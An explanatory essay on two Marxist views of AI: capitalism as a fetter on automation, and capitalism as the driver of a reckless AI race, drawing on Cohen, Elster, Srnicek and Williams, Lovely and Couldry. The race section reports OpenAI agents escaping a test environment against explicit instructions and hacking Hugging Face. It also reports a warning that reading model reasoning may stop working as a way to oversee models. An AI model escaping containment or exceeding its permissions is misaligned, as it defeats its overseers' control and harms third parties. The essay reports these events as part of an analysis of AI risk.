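# Capitalism as a brake on AI and as the driver of an AI race: two Marxist diagnoses

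## What do the two diagnoses say?

Marxism is a tradition of social and economic thought based on the work of Karl Marx (1818–1883). Much of it concerns capitalism, the system in which private owners of factories, offices and machines hire other people for wages and sell the product for a profit. Marxists have long asked how capitalism affects technology, and two of their answers concern artificial intelligence (AI). Some think capitalism is a brake that keeps machines from doing far more useful work. Others think it drives a race in which rival companies build powerful AI faster than they can make it safe.

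Each diagnosis has a problem, a cause and a remedy. The cause is much the same in both, private ownership for profit, but the problems and remedies are nearly opposite.

### Ovens, owners and profit

In Marx's vocabulary, the *forces of production* are the tools, machines, knowledge and human skill with which a society produces. The *relations of production* are the terms on which people own, control and work with those forces. In a bakery, the ovens, the recipes and the bakers' skill are forces of production. If one family owns the shop, keeps the profit and pays the bakers by the hour, those arrangements are relations of production. If the bakers bought the shop and ran it as a cooperative, the relations of production would change completely, even if the ovens and the bread stayed the same.

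Marxists distinguish the forces of production from property relations because they think the two can come into conflict. Marx wrote in *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859) that property relations which once helped the forces of production grow at some point become their "fetters". *Fettering* is now the usual word for this, and it covers both slower growth of the forces of production and poorer use of them.

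*Accumulation* means investing profit in order to make more profit. A baker accumulates by spending the year's profit on a second shop, in the hope that it will pay for a third, rather than on a holiday. The technology industry does the same with larger sums. Nick Beams reported in *AI development and the contradictions of capitalism* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026) that Amazon planned to invest $200 billion in 2026, up from $130 billion the year before. Amazon's share price fell on the news because investors doubted that the spending would earn enough. Both diagnoses start from the fact that investors judged the new data centres by their expected return, not by whether they would be good for anyone else.

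### Capitalism as a brake

The first diagnosis comes down to a short chain of claims:

1. Under capitalism, owners build and use the technology that they expect to profit from.
2. What is useful is often not what is profitable, so owners leave a good deal of useful automation unbuilt, or built but unused.
3. A different economic system would release it.

Suppose a care home could buy a lifting machine that would spare its night staff a lot of back pain. Over a year, the machine costs more than the wages of the extra person who now helps with the lifting, so the owner does not buy it. The owner has compared only these two costs, and neither includes the staff's back pain.

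One can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion, because a planned economy or a worker-owned care home might also pass over the machine, or might never have invented it. Anyone who claims that capitalism fetters technology is comparing capitalism with some other system, and has to show that the other system would do better.

The best-known recent holders of this view are Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, who set it out in Critical Legal Thinking's *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013). They complained that an age which had expected space travel was getting "marginally better consumer gadgetry". Their position, known as *left accelerationism*, is that the left should take over advanced technology and extend it beyond what capitalism allows. For example, while a trade union might fight to keep supermarket cashiers, a left accelerationist would rather automate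 every till and fight for the savings to go towards shorter hours or a basic income, and not only to shareholders. The cover of their later book, *Inventing the Future*, called for "full automation" and "universal basic income", according to AlgorithmWatch's *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*.

The name "accelerationism" causes confusion because other people use it for very different politics. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Benjamin Noys (2025) separates the left-wing version from two others. One is "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a current in the technology business whose supporters want companies to develop AI free of regulation. The other belongs to far-right extremists who hope to speed up social conflict through violence. Noys, who coined the term and has always criticized the movement, thinks its left wing has largely faded, with "very few accelerationists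 standing".

The worry about fetters has outlived the movement, though in altered forms. Beams thinks AI may bring the greatest advance in the forces of production in human history, and that it is colliding with the profit system. Beams means a financial collision, not slow progress. Either the investments fail to pay, or they pay so well that AI wipes out long-established firms and their lenders. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, argues in The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* that any technology could develop along many paths, and that capitalism steers it down the profitable one and leaves the others undeveloped. Morozov asks what language models might become if communities chose the training data and nobody needed to make money from the result.

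The brake diagnosis has a strong version, in which capitalism gives us less technology than we could have, and a weak version, in which it gives us plenty, but of the wrong sort or for the wrong purposes. Williams and Srnicek allowed for both when they wrote that capitalism had begun to "constrain the productive forces of technology", or at least to direct them towards "needlessly narrow ends". Fast progress in AI would count heavily against the strong version but hardly at all against the weak one.

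### Capitalism as the driver of a race

The second diagnosis is mostly about *frontier laboratories*, the few companies that train the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, and Google DeepMind. A bank that pays to use one of their models for customer service is not a frontier laboratory.

The claims about these companies run as follows:

1. A firm must match its rivals or fail, whatever its owner would prefer.
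2. Care costs time and money.
3. So firms take risks that none of them would choose if it stood alone.

Road haulage shows the mechanism on a small scale. Suppose two firms bid for the same contract, and one quotes a lower price by making its drivers work through the night. The other, which rests its drivers properly, has to copy its rival or lose the work. Both may end up with exhausted drivers, even though both owners would have liked them rested. AI companies face the same pressure over testing, because while one spends months looking for dangerous behaviour in a new model, a competitor can release its own.

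This pressure comes from competition and has little to do with greed. Marx wrote of the "coercive laws" of competition because they act on generous owners as well as mean ones, so replacing a reckless chief executive with a conscientious one would change less than we might hope. People who reason this way therefore tend to want rules that bind every firm at once. Governments dealt with tired lorry drivers, for example, by limiting driving hours across the whole trade, so that no haulier lost a contract for being careful.

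The journalist Garrison Lovely gives the newest book-length version of the argument. In *"Sam Altman Would Hate It." My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder* (2026), Lovely expects unregulated competitors to do "whatever amount of alignment helps them compete best", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want. Nick Couldry makes a related case in *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), an article in the American socialist magazine Jacobin. Couldry's main evidence is a September 2026 blog post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki warned that the company was losing its ability to check what its models were doing by reading their written reasoning. Pachocki also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over its own further development and humans risk losing control of where it leads. Yet Pachocki proposed only pacing this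 work, not halting it, arguing that it is "the only way to remain at the AI frontier".

This remark is very nearly the race argument, made by someone inside the race. But it is only one remark by one scientist, and Couldry also reports that about three weeks later OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had been about to release, so a company under real competitive pressure can evidently still stop, at least once.

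Couldry's charge is also wider than the three claims above. Couldry objects that companies develop extraordinarily powerful computing almost entirely for economic ends, which a single firm with no rivals could also do. Lovely puts more weight on the rivalry itself. An agreement among the companies might therefore solve much of the problem Lovely describes, but it would not solve the main problem Couldry describes.

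### What "safe" means

Writers use the word *safety* for everything from offensive chatbots to human extinction, so it needs a definition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a survey with over a hundred contributing experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists them as malicious use, malfunctions (including a possible loss of control) and "systemic" risks such as upheaval in the labour market.

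In the dispute between the two diagnoses, safety means protection from misuse, such as a criminal using a model to help with a cyberattack, and from systems that their makers cannot control. Leigh Phillips describes a 2026 case of lost control in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). According to Phillips, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation from one another, got out of their test environment, went onto the open internet against explicit instructions and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

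Lost jobs and concentrated wealth are also serious harms, but their role in the argument differs from that of losing control of AI. A left accelerationist wants machines to take over people's jobs, provided that the people share in the proceeds, but no one in either camp wants machines that their makers cannot control.

### Too slow or too fast?

If capitalism is a brake in the strong sense, AI and automation are moving too slowly and should be freed from it, whereas if capitalism drives a race, AI is moving too fast and should be restrained. Williams and Srnicek wrote in 2013 that they wanted "to accelerate the process of technological evolution". Lovely settled on "stop" after going through the possible remedies for what the AI companies are attempting.

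Supporters of both diagnoses would vote to take a country's AI companies into public ownership, but they would hope for opposite results. People who think capitalism holds AI back should expect more useful automation, because the new owners could build things that never looked profitable. People who think capitalism drives an AI race should expect the work to become slower and more careful, because nobody would have a competitor to beat. They might add that other countries would still have AI companies.

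The two diagnoses conflict more openly over proposals that have reached Washington. In September 2026, Phillips reports, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI research until the United States had a strict safety regime. On Lovely's view, such a law does what the companies cannot do for themselves. A consistent left accelerationist would find it harder to support, because the pause would add a new limit on technology to those capitalism already imposes and leave the companies' ownership unchanged.

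The two camps differ partly because they wrote at different times. Williams and Srnicek published nine years before ChatGPT came out, when it was reasonable to find new technology, such as the latest phone, disappointing. Lovely and Couldry were writing in 2026, when the AI laboratories' own staff were warning about what they were making. But the conflict isn't only about timing, since Beams and Morozov were still blaming capitalism for wasting AI's potential after the race had begun.

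### What both sides take for granted

The two camps agree that private investors and managers choose what kind of AI to build and how fast, that they choose with profit in mind, and that the public has almost no say. Williams and Srnicek complained of the "enslavement of technoscience to capitalist objectives". Morozov observes that "nobody voted to make chatting to bots part of everyday life", and that the chat window was a product decision that encouraged people to grow attached. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Lovely described the divide that matters as one between people who want AI to be more profitable and people who want it to be more human, a description that a left accelerationist could accept as written.

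They also agree that AI is, or soon will be, very powerful. A third group on the left thinks AI's powers are mostly hype, so its members see no great technology to release and no dangerous one to restrain. Its most prominent members are the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. Among Marxists, Costello (2026), in *Beyond the Hype*, calls "artificial intelligence" more a clever marketing term than an accurate description of any technology. Dan Kagan-Kans, in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, found one left-wing magazine after another describing chatbots as a kind of autocomplete. That description is hard to reconcile with the break-in at Hugging Face.

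## How can capitalism hold back technology that it develops so fast?

Marx wrote in the 1859 Preface that relations of production begin as "forms of development of the productive forces" and later "turn into their fetters." He expected a period of social revolution to follow, in which new relations would replace the old.

Medieval guilds restricted who could make cloth and how many apprentices they could have. These rules did little harm while weavers worked at home with a loom or two, but they hindered anyone who wanted fifty looms under one roof. In *The German Ideology*, Marx and his collaborator Friedrich Engels wrote that private property had become as much of a fetter on large-scale industry as the guilds had been on manufacture.

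In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, Marx wrote in a single sentence that capital tends "to heighten the productive forces boundlessly" and also "to restrict the forces of production". The socialist writer Michael Pröbsting quotes the passage in *AI, Marxism & productive forces*, published by Links. It is odd to call capitalism a fetter on technology that advances faster every year.

The Preface does little to clear this up because Marx left its main terms either undefined or defined only by one another, as Sayer (1987) pointed out in *The Violence of Abstraction*. The philosopher G. A. Cohen supplied most of the precision more than a century later.

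### What counts as a fetter?

G. A. Cohen (1941–2009) published *Karl Marx's Theory of History: A Defence* in 1978, when most Marxist intellectuals no longer believed the theory it defended. The New Left preferred to explain history by class struggle, as Vivek Chibber (2011) recounts in *What is living and what is dead in the marxist theory of history*, and Cohen's book revived the older view.

On that view, the forces of production tend to grow throughout history, and a society has its particular relations of production because they suit further growth. In an essay in Roemer's *Analytical Marxism* (1986), G. A. Cohen compared this to saying that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Capitalism likewise exists because it is good at raising productivity. Once it no longer suits further growth, it is a fetter, though its ruling class may stay in power for some time.

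In *History, Labour, and Freedom* (1988), G. A. Cohen asked what "fetter" would have to mean for this theory to work. The meaning has to make it believable both that class societies will sooner or later fetter their forces of production and that people will then overthrow the relations of production responsible.

On one reading, capitalism fetters technology only when technology stops improving. Marx gave this reading some support in the Preface, where he wrote that no social order perishes until it has developed all the forces of production it has room for. But there is little reason to expect capitalism to reach this point, because competing firms have to keep improving their methods. G. A. Cohen rejected this reading and accepted that technology can be fettered while it is still improving.

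*Development fettering* is the weaker claim that technology improves more slowly under capitalism than it would under another economic system. This removes the contradiction, since capitalism could improve technology by 3% a year and still be a fetter if another system would manage 4%. The political theorist Jon Elster reads Marx this way in Roemer's collection, and thinks Marx expected progress under capitalism to keep accelerating even while it fell behind what communism could do.

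People seem unlikely to revolt over this, because revolutions are dangerous and the extra percentage point is a guess about a society that does not yet exist. Elster argued that workers who were doing tolerably well would not take the risk, and G. A. Cohen also abandoned the idea that development fettering leads to revolution.

Elster also doubted that communism would develop technology faster than capitalism. To do so, it would have to search harder for new techniques or choose better among the ones it found. Marx had at least the outline of an argument that it would choose better, based on how capitalists weigh a machine's price against wages. Elster called the belief that it would search harder "largely Utopian".

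G. A. Cohen therefore moved to *use fettering*, in which people use existing technology less well than they would under another system. He claimed that capitalism is very good at creating advanced technology but gets in the way of using it well. His example was computers, which under capitalism put some people out of work and make other people's jobs duller, when they could give everyone a better balance of work, leisure and education. Use fettering is also easier to resent than a slow growth rate, because unemployed people can see factories standing idle.

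Marx had a similar idea. The blog post *Der Gefesselte Marx* quotes a list from the *Grundrisse* of the limits built into capital. One is the "restriction of the production of use values by exchange value". A loaf's use value is that someone can eat it, and its exchange value is what it can be sold for. A baker who works for profit stops baking when the next loaf won't sell at a good enough price, even if people nearby are hungry.

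A system can be good at developing technology but bad at using it, or the reverse, so G. A. Cohen also proposed a test that combines the two. Under this test, a system is a fetter if it keeps output on a path that is "less high than it could be". The test concerns how much people get from their technology over time, which depends on both how good the technology is and how well they use it.

### A worked example

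Imagine two societies that start with identical machines, which could do 100 units of good a year if people used them as well as possible. The capitalist society improves its machines by 3% a year but gets only half of the possible good out of them, because it leaves some idle and uses others to make things that nobody much needs. The alternative society improves its machines by only 2% a year but gets 80% of the possible good.

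| Year | Capitalist society: possible good | Capitalist society: actual good | Alternative society: possible good | Alternative society: actual good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 80 |
| 20 | 181 | 90 | 149 | 119 |
| 50 | 438 | 219 | 269 | 215 |
| 100 | 1,922 | 961 | 724 | 580 |

The capitalist society has the better machines from the first year, so there is no development fettering here, but there is use fettering throughout. On the combined test, capitalism is a fetter for the first 48 years, because its people get less from better machines than their neighbours get from worse ones. After that, its faster growth makes up for the waste.

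Which society is better depends on how far ahead we look. Most adults alive in year 0 would do better in the alternative society, but most of their great-grandchildren would do worse. The total good done since year 0 does not become greater in the capitalist society until about year 76. Elster's version also allows the reverse, where a country that abandons capitalism early falls behind for a while and overtakes later.

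The percentages are imaginary, and different ones would give a different answer. But in this example, if a trade union or a new law raised the capitalist society's use of its machines from 50% to 80%, that society would outperform the alternative from the first year, without changing its economic system.

### More bread or shorter days?

G. A. Cohen's main reason for thinking that capitalism uses its technology badly was the *output bias*, its tendency to turn higher productivity into more output and not into less work. Bertram (2024), in *G.A. Cohen on the output bias*, goes through the argument, which has roughly six steps:

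1. A firm must keep trying to make more money or go bankrupt, whatever its managers would like to do.
2. Firms therefore keep looking for ways to produce more in each hour of work.
3. Every improvement offers a choice between making the same amount in less time and making more in the same time, or some mixture of the two.
4. A firm that chooses shorter hours gives up the extra sales and grows weaker than its rivals, so firms tend to choose more output.
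5. Somebody has to buy the extra output, so firms spend heavily on making people want it. Nobody spends that kind of money advertising a free afternoon.
6. Once people have enough, free time would do them more good than more goods, but the system goes on favouring goods.

Step 4 is the most important step in the argument that capitalism, in G. A. Cohen's phrase, "brings society to the threshold of abundance and locks the door". Suppose a bakery's staff bake 1,000 loaves in an eight-hour day, for £1,000 in wages, and a new oven lets them do it in four hours. If the owner sends them home after four hours on full pay, each loaf still costs £1 in wages. A competitor who buys the same oven and keeps its staff for the full eight hours gets 2,000 loaves for the same wages, or 50p a loaf, and can undercut the first bakery.

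Step 6 is easier to dispute, because people may prefer the goods. G. A. Cohen replied that very few people would keep doing their jobs unpaid if they had the money anyway. He did not want to say that advertisers had simply duped people into wanting the goods. The sociologist Max Weber had noticed a similar attitude to work among farm labourers in Silesia, who did half the work for the same total pay when an employer doubled their wages.

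Yet workers seldom insist on shorter hours. Bertram finds G. A. Cohen's explanation for this weak and offers a better one. Governments encourage people to borrow, above all to buy homes, and someone with a mortgage needs a full-time wage. People also have to keep up with those around them just to look respectable.

The output bias is only a tendency, and G. A. Cohen accepted that unions and governments could resist it. A legal limit that binds every firm, such as one on lorry drivers' hours, need not put any of them at a disadvantage. In 1978 he thought such resistance had achieved little since the 1920s, which now looks too pessimistic. Bertram cites work by the economists Samuel Bowles and Yongjin Park, who found that working hours had fallen since 1870 by about half in continental Europe and about a third in English-speaking countries. Germans worked 231 hours a year more than Americans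 in 1960, but 365 hours fewer by 1998.

These figures show that two capitalist countries can divide productivity gains very differently between output and shorter hours. They don't refute the output bias, because hours can fall a good deal while most of the gain goes into output.

A bigger problem for socialists is that the argument is more about markets than about capitalists. If the bakers owned the bakery together, they would still face the same competitor selling 50p loaves. G. A. Cohen saw this in 1978 and concluded that only in a planned economy would people be free to choose shorter hours. Soviet planners had mostly chosen higher output instead, but Cohen hoped that political change there would shift their priorities. Bertram thinks rivalry between states helps explain the Soviet choice.

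By the end of his life G. A. Cohen had accepted that a complex economy can hardly do without markets. As far as Bertram knows, he never reconsidered what this meant for the output bias. If the 1978 argument is right, it seriously weakens any plan that relies on worker-owned firms to shorten the working week.

### Better for whom?

In *Minimalist Historical Materialism*, the philosopher Joshua Cohen points out a gap in the combined test: "less high than it could be" has no settled meaning until we know what the "output" is. G. A. Cohen had suggested that something closer to the standard of living might be a better measure than gross national product. That makes sense for a critic of the output bias, who can hardly count more unwanted goods as success. But G. A. Cohen's theory doesn't settle whether someone who works longer for more pay has a higher or lower standard of living, and it can't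 simply leave the matter to each person's preferences.

The trouble gets worse with more than one person. Suppose three people have 10 units of well-being each, and a change of system leaves them with 20, 8 and 8. The average rises to 12, but the minimum falls to 8. Someone who cares about the average will call the old system a fetter, while someone who cares about the worst-off will say that of the new one.

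We could try to avoid choosing by requiring only Pareto efficiency, which means that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. But both of these arrangements might meet that requirement, and then we couldn't use it to decide which system should replace which. Joshua Cohen doubts that history instead favours whichever system produces the largest total. He adds that it might not be good news if it did, since a large total can coexist with a lot of misery.

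Joshua Cohen does not find it promising to defend the theory by replying that the great changes of the past, such as the rise of capitalism, were improvements by any sensible measure.

A more modest reply works better. The objection is very damaging to a theory meant to explain all of history, because such a theory needs one measure that fits every society. It is less damaging to a claim about one technology. Someone who thinks capitalism makes poor use of hospital scanners can name a measure, such as the waiting times of the poorest patients, and we can check it. Different measures also sometimes agree. If a city has unemployed builders, idle cranes and homeless families, it may be possible to make some people better off without making anyone worse off.

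### Would another system innovate at all?

Ellen Meiksins Wood, a Marxist historian, made a different objection to the theory. In her London Review of Books review of G. A. Cohen's last book, *Why Not Socialism?*, she argued that he had mistaken a feature peculiar to capitalism for a law of history. People in every age have invented things, and useful inventions seldom disappear, but only under capitalism must producers keep raising productivity to survive.

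Wood was drawing on the historian Robert Brenner, whose essay in Roemer's collection explains the difference. A peasant family with its own land could feed itself without competing with anyone, and a lord could live by taking part of its crop by force, so neither had to find a cheaper way to grow wheat. A farmer who rents land in a competitive market and must sell the crop to pay the rent has to find one. Brenner concluded that capitalist growth is more limited and surprising than people tend to suppose.

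If this is right, development fettering is hard to defend. The claim needs an alternative that would improve technology faster, and Wood's history suggests that ending capitalism might also remove the main reason producers improve technology. Wood did not draw that conclusion in the review and, as a socialist, wanted to take as many goods and services as possible out of the market.

One can answer that the past does not settle the matter, because no earlier society had large public laboratories or universities full of engineers. A future society might innovate through those without any threat of bankruptcy. This answer is fair but incomplete. Besides saying that socialism would be free of capitalism's obstacles, anyone who believes in development fettering has to explain what would make people search for new techniques, and why they would search harder than firms that risk bankruptcy.

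Wood's argument barely affects the claim of use fettering, because G. A. Cohen had already granted that capitalism is very good at creating technology and objected instead to how it uses that technology. The difficulty is fixing the bad use without losing the innovation. Wood asked whether a "socialist" market could work without the same competitive pressures that drive capitalists. A market that keeps those pressures probably keeps the output bias too, but removing them may end the steady improvement that made shorter hours possible.

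### Machines made for profit

Pröbsting thinks it is a mistake to assume, as talk of fetters suggests, that technology is sound and only needs to be freed. He says Srnicek and Williams are among those who make this mistake. In his Links article, he quotes the Japanese philosopher Kohei Saito, who complains that Marxists have treated the forces of production "as if they were neutral forces" that workers could simply take over. Owners influence which machines exist as well as how people use them. Pröbsting also quotes Fred Magdoff and John Bellamy Foster, who say that capitalism has favoured fossil fuels and toxic synthetic chemicals because the companies that profited did not have to pay for the damage.

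How useful a machine would be after a change of ownership depends on the machine. A bakery's oven would serve a cooperative as well as it served the family that owned the shop. If a cooperative took over software that times warehouse workers' every movement, it might use parts of it to plan deliveries but would probably discard the rest. Public ownership of the factory would not make a hypersonic missile, one of Pröbsting's examples, useful to anybody. He classes AI with the missile as an example of what Marx and Engels called "destructive forces".

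That last step is hasty, since a model that can help to design a weapon can also help to design a drug. Even so, the objection changes what we have to compare to show fettering. In the worked example, both societies had the same kind of machines and differed only in how quickly they improved them and how well they used them. If another system would have built different machines, we can't place the two systems on one scale until we decide what the machines are for. Pröbsting himself still makes an ordinary claim of development fettering, since he believes that manufacturers hold back long-lasting light bulbs and smartphones because they would be less profitable.

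### Making the claim testable

"Capitalism fetters AI" is too vague to be true or false. A version that somebody could check is that if public hospitals owned the software that reads X-rays, within five years the poorest tenth of patients would get their results sooner than they do when private firms own it. This may well be wrong, but it specifies a technology, a fault in how people use it, an alternative owner, a measure, a group of people and a date.

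A claim about development fettering must also explain what would make socialism improve the technology faster or in a better direction, and it should count the losses under socialism as well as the gains. Otherwise we would be comparing capitalism as it is, waste included, with an imagined socialism that has no budget limits.

The hardest part is finding an alternative to compare with capitalism. Comparing Germany with the United States shows what different labour laws and unions can do, but both countries are capitalist. The Soviet Union was not capitalist, but it was also poorer, was in an arms race, and had no free elections in which its people could have voted for a shorter working week. A public hospital in a capitalist country is a cleaner comparison, but it buys its scanners from private firms, so it is better evidence of who uses a technology well than of who would have invented it.

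## What is supposed to keep automation below its potential?

By the 1860s Americans had invented a machine for breaking stones, but the English still broke them by hand. Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* that this was because English labourers were paid so little that the machine would have cost their employers more. He wrote that English women hauled canal boats in place of horses for much the same reason.

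Other writers blame patents, monopolies or badly chosen research. It matters who is right, because a higher minimum wage might get the stone-breaking machine into use but would do nothing about a patent.

### Marx's rule

A society saves labour whenever it builds a machine that takes less work to make than it replaces. An employer instead compares the machine's price with the wages it would save. Marx expected the two comparisons to give different results, because on his theory workers add more value than they receive in wages, and the employer keeps the difference.

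Suppose a job takes 6,000 hours of work, and the workers' wages buy goods that took only 3,000 hours to make. A machine that could do the whole job takes 4,000 hours to make and sells for its full value. Using it would save society 2,000 hours of work. But the employer would have to pay the equivalent of 4,000 hours for the machine to save the equivalent of 3,000 in wages, and so keeps the workers.

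The rule makes a difference here only for machines that take between 3,000 and 6,000 hours of labour to make. An employer would buy a machine that took less, and nobody should want one that took more. Many machines fall well below this range, so the rule doesn't affect them. In Marx's own example, a steam-plough did for threepence what 66 men did for fifteen shillings, a sixtieth of the cost.

Marx's best evidence came from changes in the law. The Factory Acts limited young children to half a day's work, so woollen mills needed two sets of them, and their parents would not accept lower pay for the half-timers. Mill owners brought in a "piecing machine" that let one older worker do the job of four or six children. A factory inspector thought the law had stimulated the machine's invention as well as its use. According to Marx, mine owners also turned to machinery only after Parliament stopped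 them from employing women and children under ten.

Marx concluded in a footnote that machinery would have a "very different scope" in a communist society. His examples also suggest that a capitalist society can widen the scope for machinery by passing a law.

### Low wages make machines cheaper too

The people who build the machine also work for wages. If they earn as little as the workers it replaces, their 4,000 hours of work cost only 2,000 hours' worth of wages. The manufacturer could sell the machine for the equivalent of 2,500 hours, make a profit, and still charge less than the wage bill of 3,000.

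Marx ruled this out by assumption. He held that the price of a machine expresses all the labour that went into it, whether it ends up as wages or as profit. In the example, the manufacturer therefore charges twice what it pays its workers. So low wages across the board keep the machine out of use only if the seller also adds a large mark-up.

In symbols, let the machine take M hours to make and save L hours. Its makers earn a wage of v per hour, the workers it would replace earn w, and the seller adds a mark-up of m. Leaving out materials, the employer buys the machine if

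(1 + m) × v × M < w × L

whereas society saves labour if M < L. When v and w are equal they cancel out, and only the mark-up separates what suits the employer from what saves labour.

If the workers replaced by the same machine earn £5 an hour, their wage bill is £30,000. The employer then buys the machine only if it costs less than that.

| Seller's mark-up | Price if the makers earn £5 an hour | Price if the makers earn £10 an hour |
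|---|---|---|
| 0% | £20,000 | £40,000 |
| 25% | £25,000 | £50,000 |
| 50% | £30,000 | £60,000 |
| 100% | £40,000 | £80,000 |

In the right-hand column, even a seller who takes no profit can't compete with workers who earn half as much as the people who build the machine. This may be closer to what happened to the stone-breaking machine, since mechanics earned more than farm labourers. A modern example would be a care worker whose job only highly paid engineers could automate. Some of that pay gap reflects a real cost, because engineers take years to train and somebody has to support them while they do.

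Mark-ups can also compound along a supply chain. If a chip maker, a data-centre company and an AI developer each add 20% to their costs, the final price can be as much as 73% above the original wages. That would be enough to keep the machine in the example out of use.

But not all of a mark-up is waste, because a machine takes labour now and saves it only later. Suppose the 6,000 hours saved come at 600 a year for ten years. A planner who discounts future savings at 5% a year would value them at about 4,600 hours today and would build the machine. At 10%, they would be worth about 3,700 hours, and the planner would reject the machine, as the capitalist did. Marx left interest out of his calculation and said that only readers full of "capitalist notions" would expect it.

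A narrower version of Marx's rule survives. Under capitalism, a useful machine goes unused when its sellers charge more for delay and risk than a sensible planner would allow, or when the people it would replace earn less, relative to the people who make it, than differences in training can explain.

### Cheap workers and full automation

In *Inventing the Future*, Srnicek and Williams (2015) make low pay central to their account of why automation has fallen short. The book's first demand is for a fully automated economy, and it cites Marx's footnote on machinery under communism. But it has to account for a worldwide slowdown in productivity growth, since replacing workers with machines on a large scale should have made each remaining worker much more productive.

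Srnicek and Williams give three answers. They think it "highly likely" that low wages discourage investment in better machines, because a company with plenty of cheap workers has little reason to upgrade. New digital technology also takes five to fifteen years to show up in productivity figures, while companies learn how to use it. Most importantly, they say, their argument "relies largely on a normative claim rather than a descriptive one". They mean that society should automate fully, whether or not it is doing so.

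That concession is honest, but it weakens their argument considerably, because a claim about what should happen can't be evidence that capitalism is preventing it. Their main figure for unused potential is that fewer than 10% of the American companies that could benefit from industrial robots had adopted them. This doesn't establish whether cheap labour was the reason, since some of those companies may have been waiting for robots to improve, or may have had too little work to use one fully.

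Their estimate of the potential is very rough. They report that machines could take over between 47% and 80% of existing jobs, and treat this as the most a political project could achieve, not as a forecast. In *Automation and the Future of Work*, Benanav compares the 47% with a later estimate from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which put only 14% of its members' jobs at high risk and expected another 32% to change significantly.

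Comparisons between countries give the cheap-labour argument some support. According to Benanav, German and Japanese manufacturers use about 60% more robots per worker than American ones. Many fast-food workers in Europe already work beside touchscreens, and they often earn more than their American counterparts. Billboards in San Francisco carried the threat that these same machines would replace staff if the minimum wage went up. But Germany and Japan also make a lot of cars, and car factories use many robots, so pay may not explain the whole difference in robot use.

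Srnicek and Williams want to encourage automation through higher minimum wages, stronger unions and state subsidies for replacing human labour. A minimum wage suits this purpose well because it raises the pay of warehouse staff but not that of the engineers who design warehouse robots. When critics warned that strikes for higher pay would lead restaurants to automate, Srnicek and Williams called the automation of such "deplorable" jobs "an unambiguous positive". They also want a basic income, partly because people who could afford to refuse the worst jobs would force employers to raise the pay for those jobs or automate them.

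A capitalist government could adopt all of these reforms. If they worked, cheap labour would be a fetter that capitalism can loosen by itself.

Housework is a harder case because much of it is unpaid. Srnicek and Williams argue that firms therefore have little incentive to automate it. This explanation is incomplete, since people buy washing machines to save their own time. Srnicek and Williams also note that household appliances have historically tended to raise expected standards of housekeeping rather than give people more free time.

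### Patents and monopolies

Two years before the book, Williams and Srnicek had pointed to another cause, "patent wars and idea monopolisation", in their manifesto in Critical Legal Thinking. They took these as evidence of capital's "increasingly retrograde approach to technology". They didn't explain how a monopoly slows technology down, but two earlier writers had.

Lenin argued in *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism*, written in 1916, that monopoly tends towards stagnation and decay, because a firm that can fix its prices has less reason to improve its methods. His example was a cartel of German bottle manufacturers that bought the patents on an American bottle-making machine and then didn't use it. But he did not think this tendency stopped progress altogether, and wrote in the same book that capitalism as a whole was growing faster than before.

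The economist Kenneth Arrow made the argument more exact in a 1962 paper on the rewards for invention. Suppose one company sells all the accounting software in a country and earns £10 million a year from it. A new program that does the accounts by itself would earn £15 million a year, but developing it would cost the equivalent of £8 million a year. The monopolist wouldn't develop it, because the program would replace its existing product and add only £5 million a year to its earnings. A newcomer with no product to replace would gain the full £15 million, so it would develop the program. Arrow himself analysed inventions that lower the cost of making an existing product, but the reasoning is the same.

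It works only if the monopolist feels safe from competitors. If a newcomer is likely to launch the program, the monopolist's old product will soon be worthless, so it has to compare £15 million with nothing. It then has a strong reason to develop the program first, or to buy the newcomer's patents and leave them unused, as the bottle makers in Lenin's example did. Monopoly is therefore most likely to slow automation where rivals are weak or easy to buy out.

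Patents make this harder to judge, because they reward inventors as well as obstructing them. Without a patent, the newcomer might spend £8 million a year on a program that the monopolist then copied. Abolishing patents would require another way to pay for research, such as public money. Arrow expected private markets to invest too little in invention, partly because inventors seldom capture the full benefit of their discoveries.

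### Fast, but in which direction?

The manifesto's last complaint is that capitalism aims technology at "needlessly narrow ends", a problem that rapid progress does not resolve. In Critical Legal Thinking, Williams and Srnicek distinguished speed from acceleration. They were criticizing the philosopher Nick Land, who believed that capitalism's speed alone would transform the world technologically and eventually leave humans behind. They replied that capitalism moves quickly only within limits that never change. Their idea of acceleration also includes navigating, or experimenting with where technology should go.

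A phone company can release a faster model every year without asking whether people need something other than a phone. Williams and Srnicek called this "relentless iterations of the same basic product". Their example of a different direction was Project Cybersyn, an attempt in Chile to manage the economy with computers and economic models while giving the public a say. They admitted that it and similar Soviet experiments failed, and blamed the political and technological limits of the time.

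The complaint is worth testing only if it names a neglected technology and explains why profit led companies away from it. A drug that cures a disease of the very poor would qualify, because the people who need it can't pay for it. A failed planning system from the 1970s is weaker evidence, since we can't tell whether capitalism held it back or it would never have worked well.

But the manifesto also made a claim about the amount of technological development, not only its direction. Near the end, Williams and Srnicek wrote that capitalism suppresses technological development "as much as" it has unleashed it. Evidence of fast progress can still count against that claim, despite the distinction between speed and acceleration.

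### Is slow growth the real problem?

Benanav argued in 2019 that there is too little demand for labour because economic growth is slow. He thinks many people misread stagnant wages and the shortage of good jobs as evidence that machines are taking the work, and he names *Inventing the Future* among his targets.

The argument rests on the identity that job growth in an industry equals the growth rate of its output minus the growth rate of output per worker. If car production rises by 3% a year and each worker makes 2% more cars, employment rises by about 1%, but if each worker makes 4% more, employment falls by about 1%.

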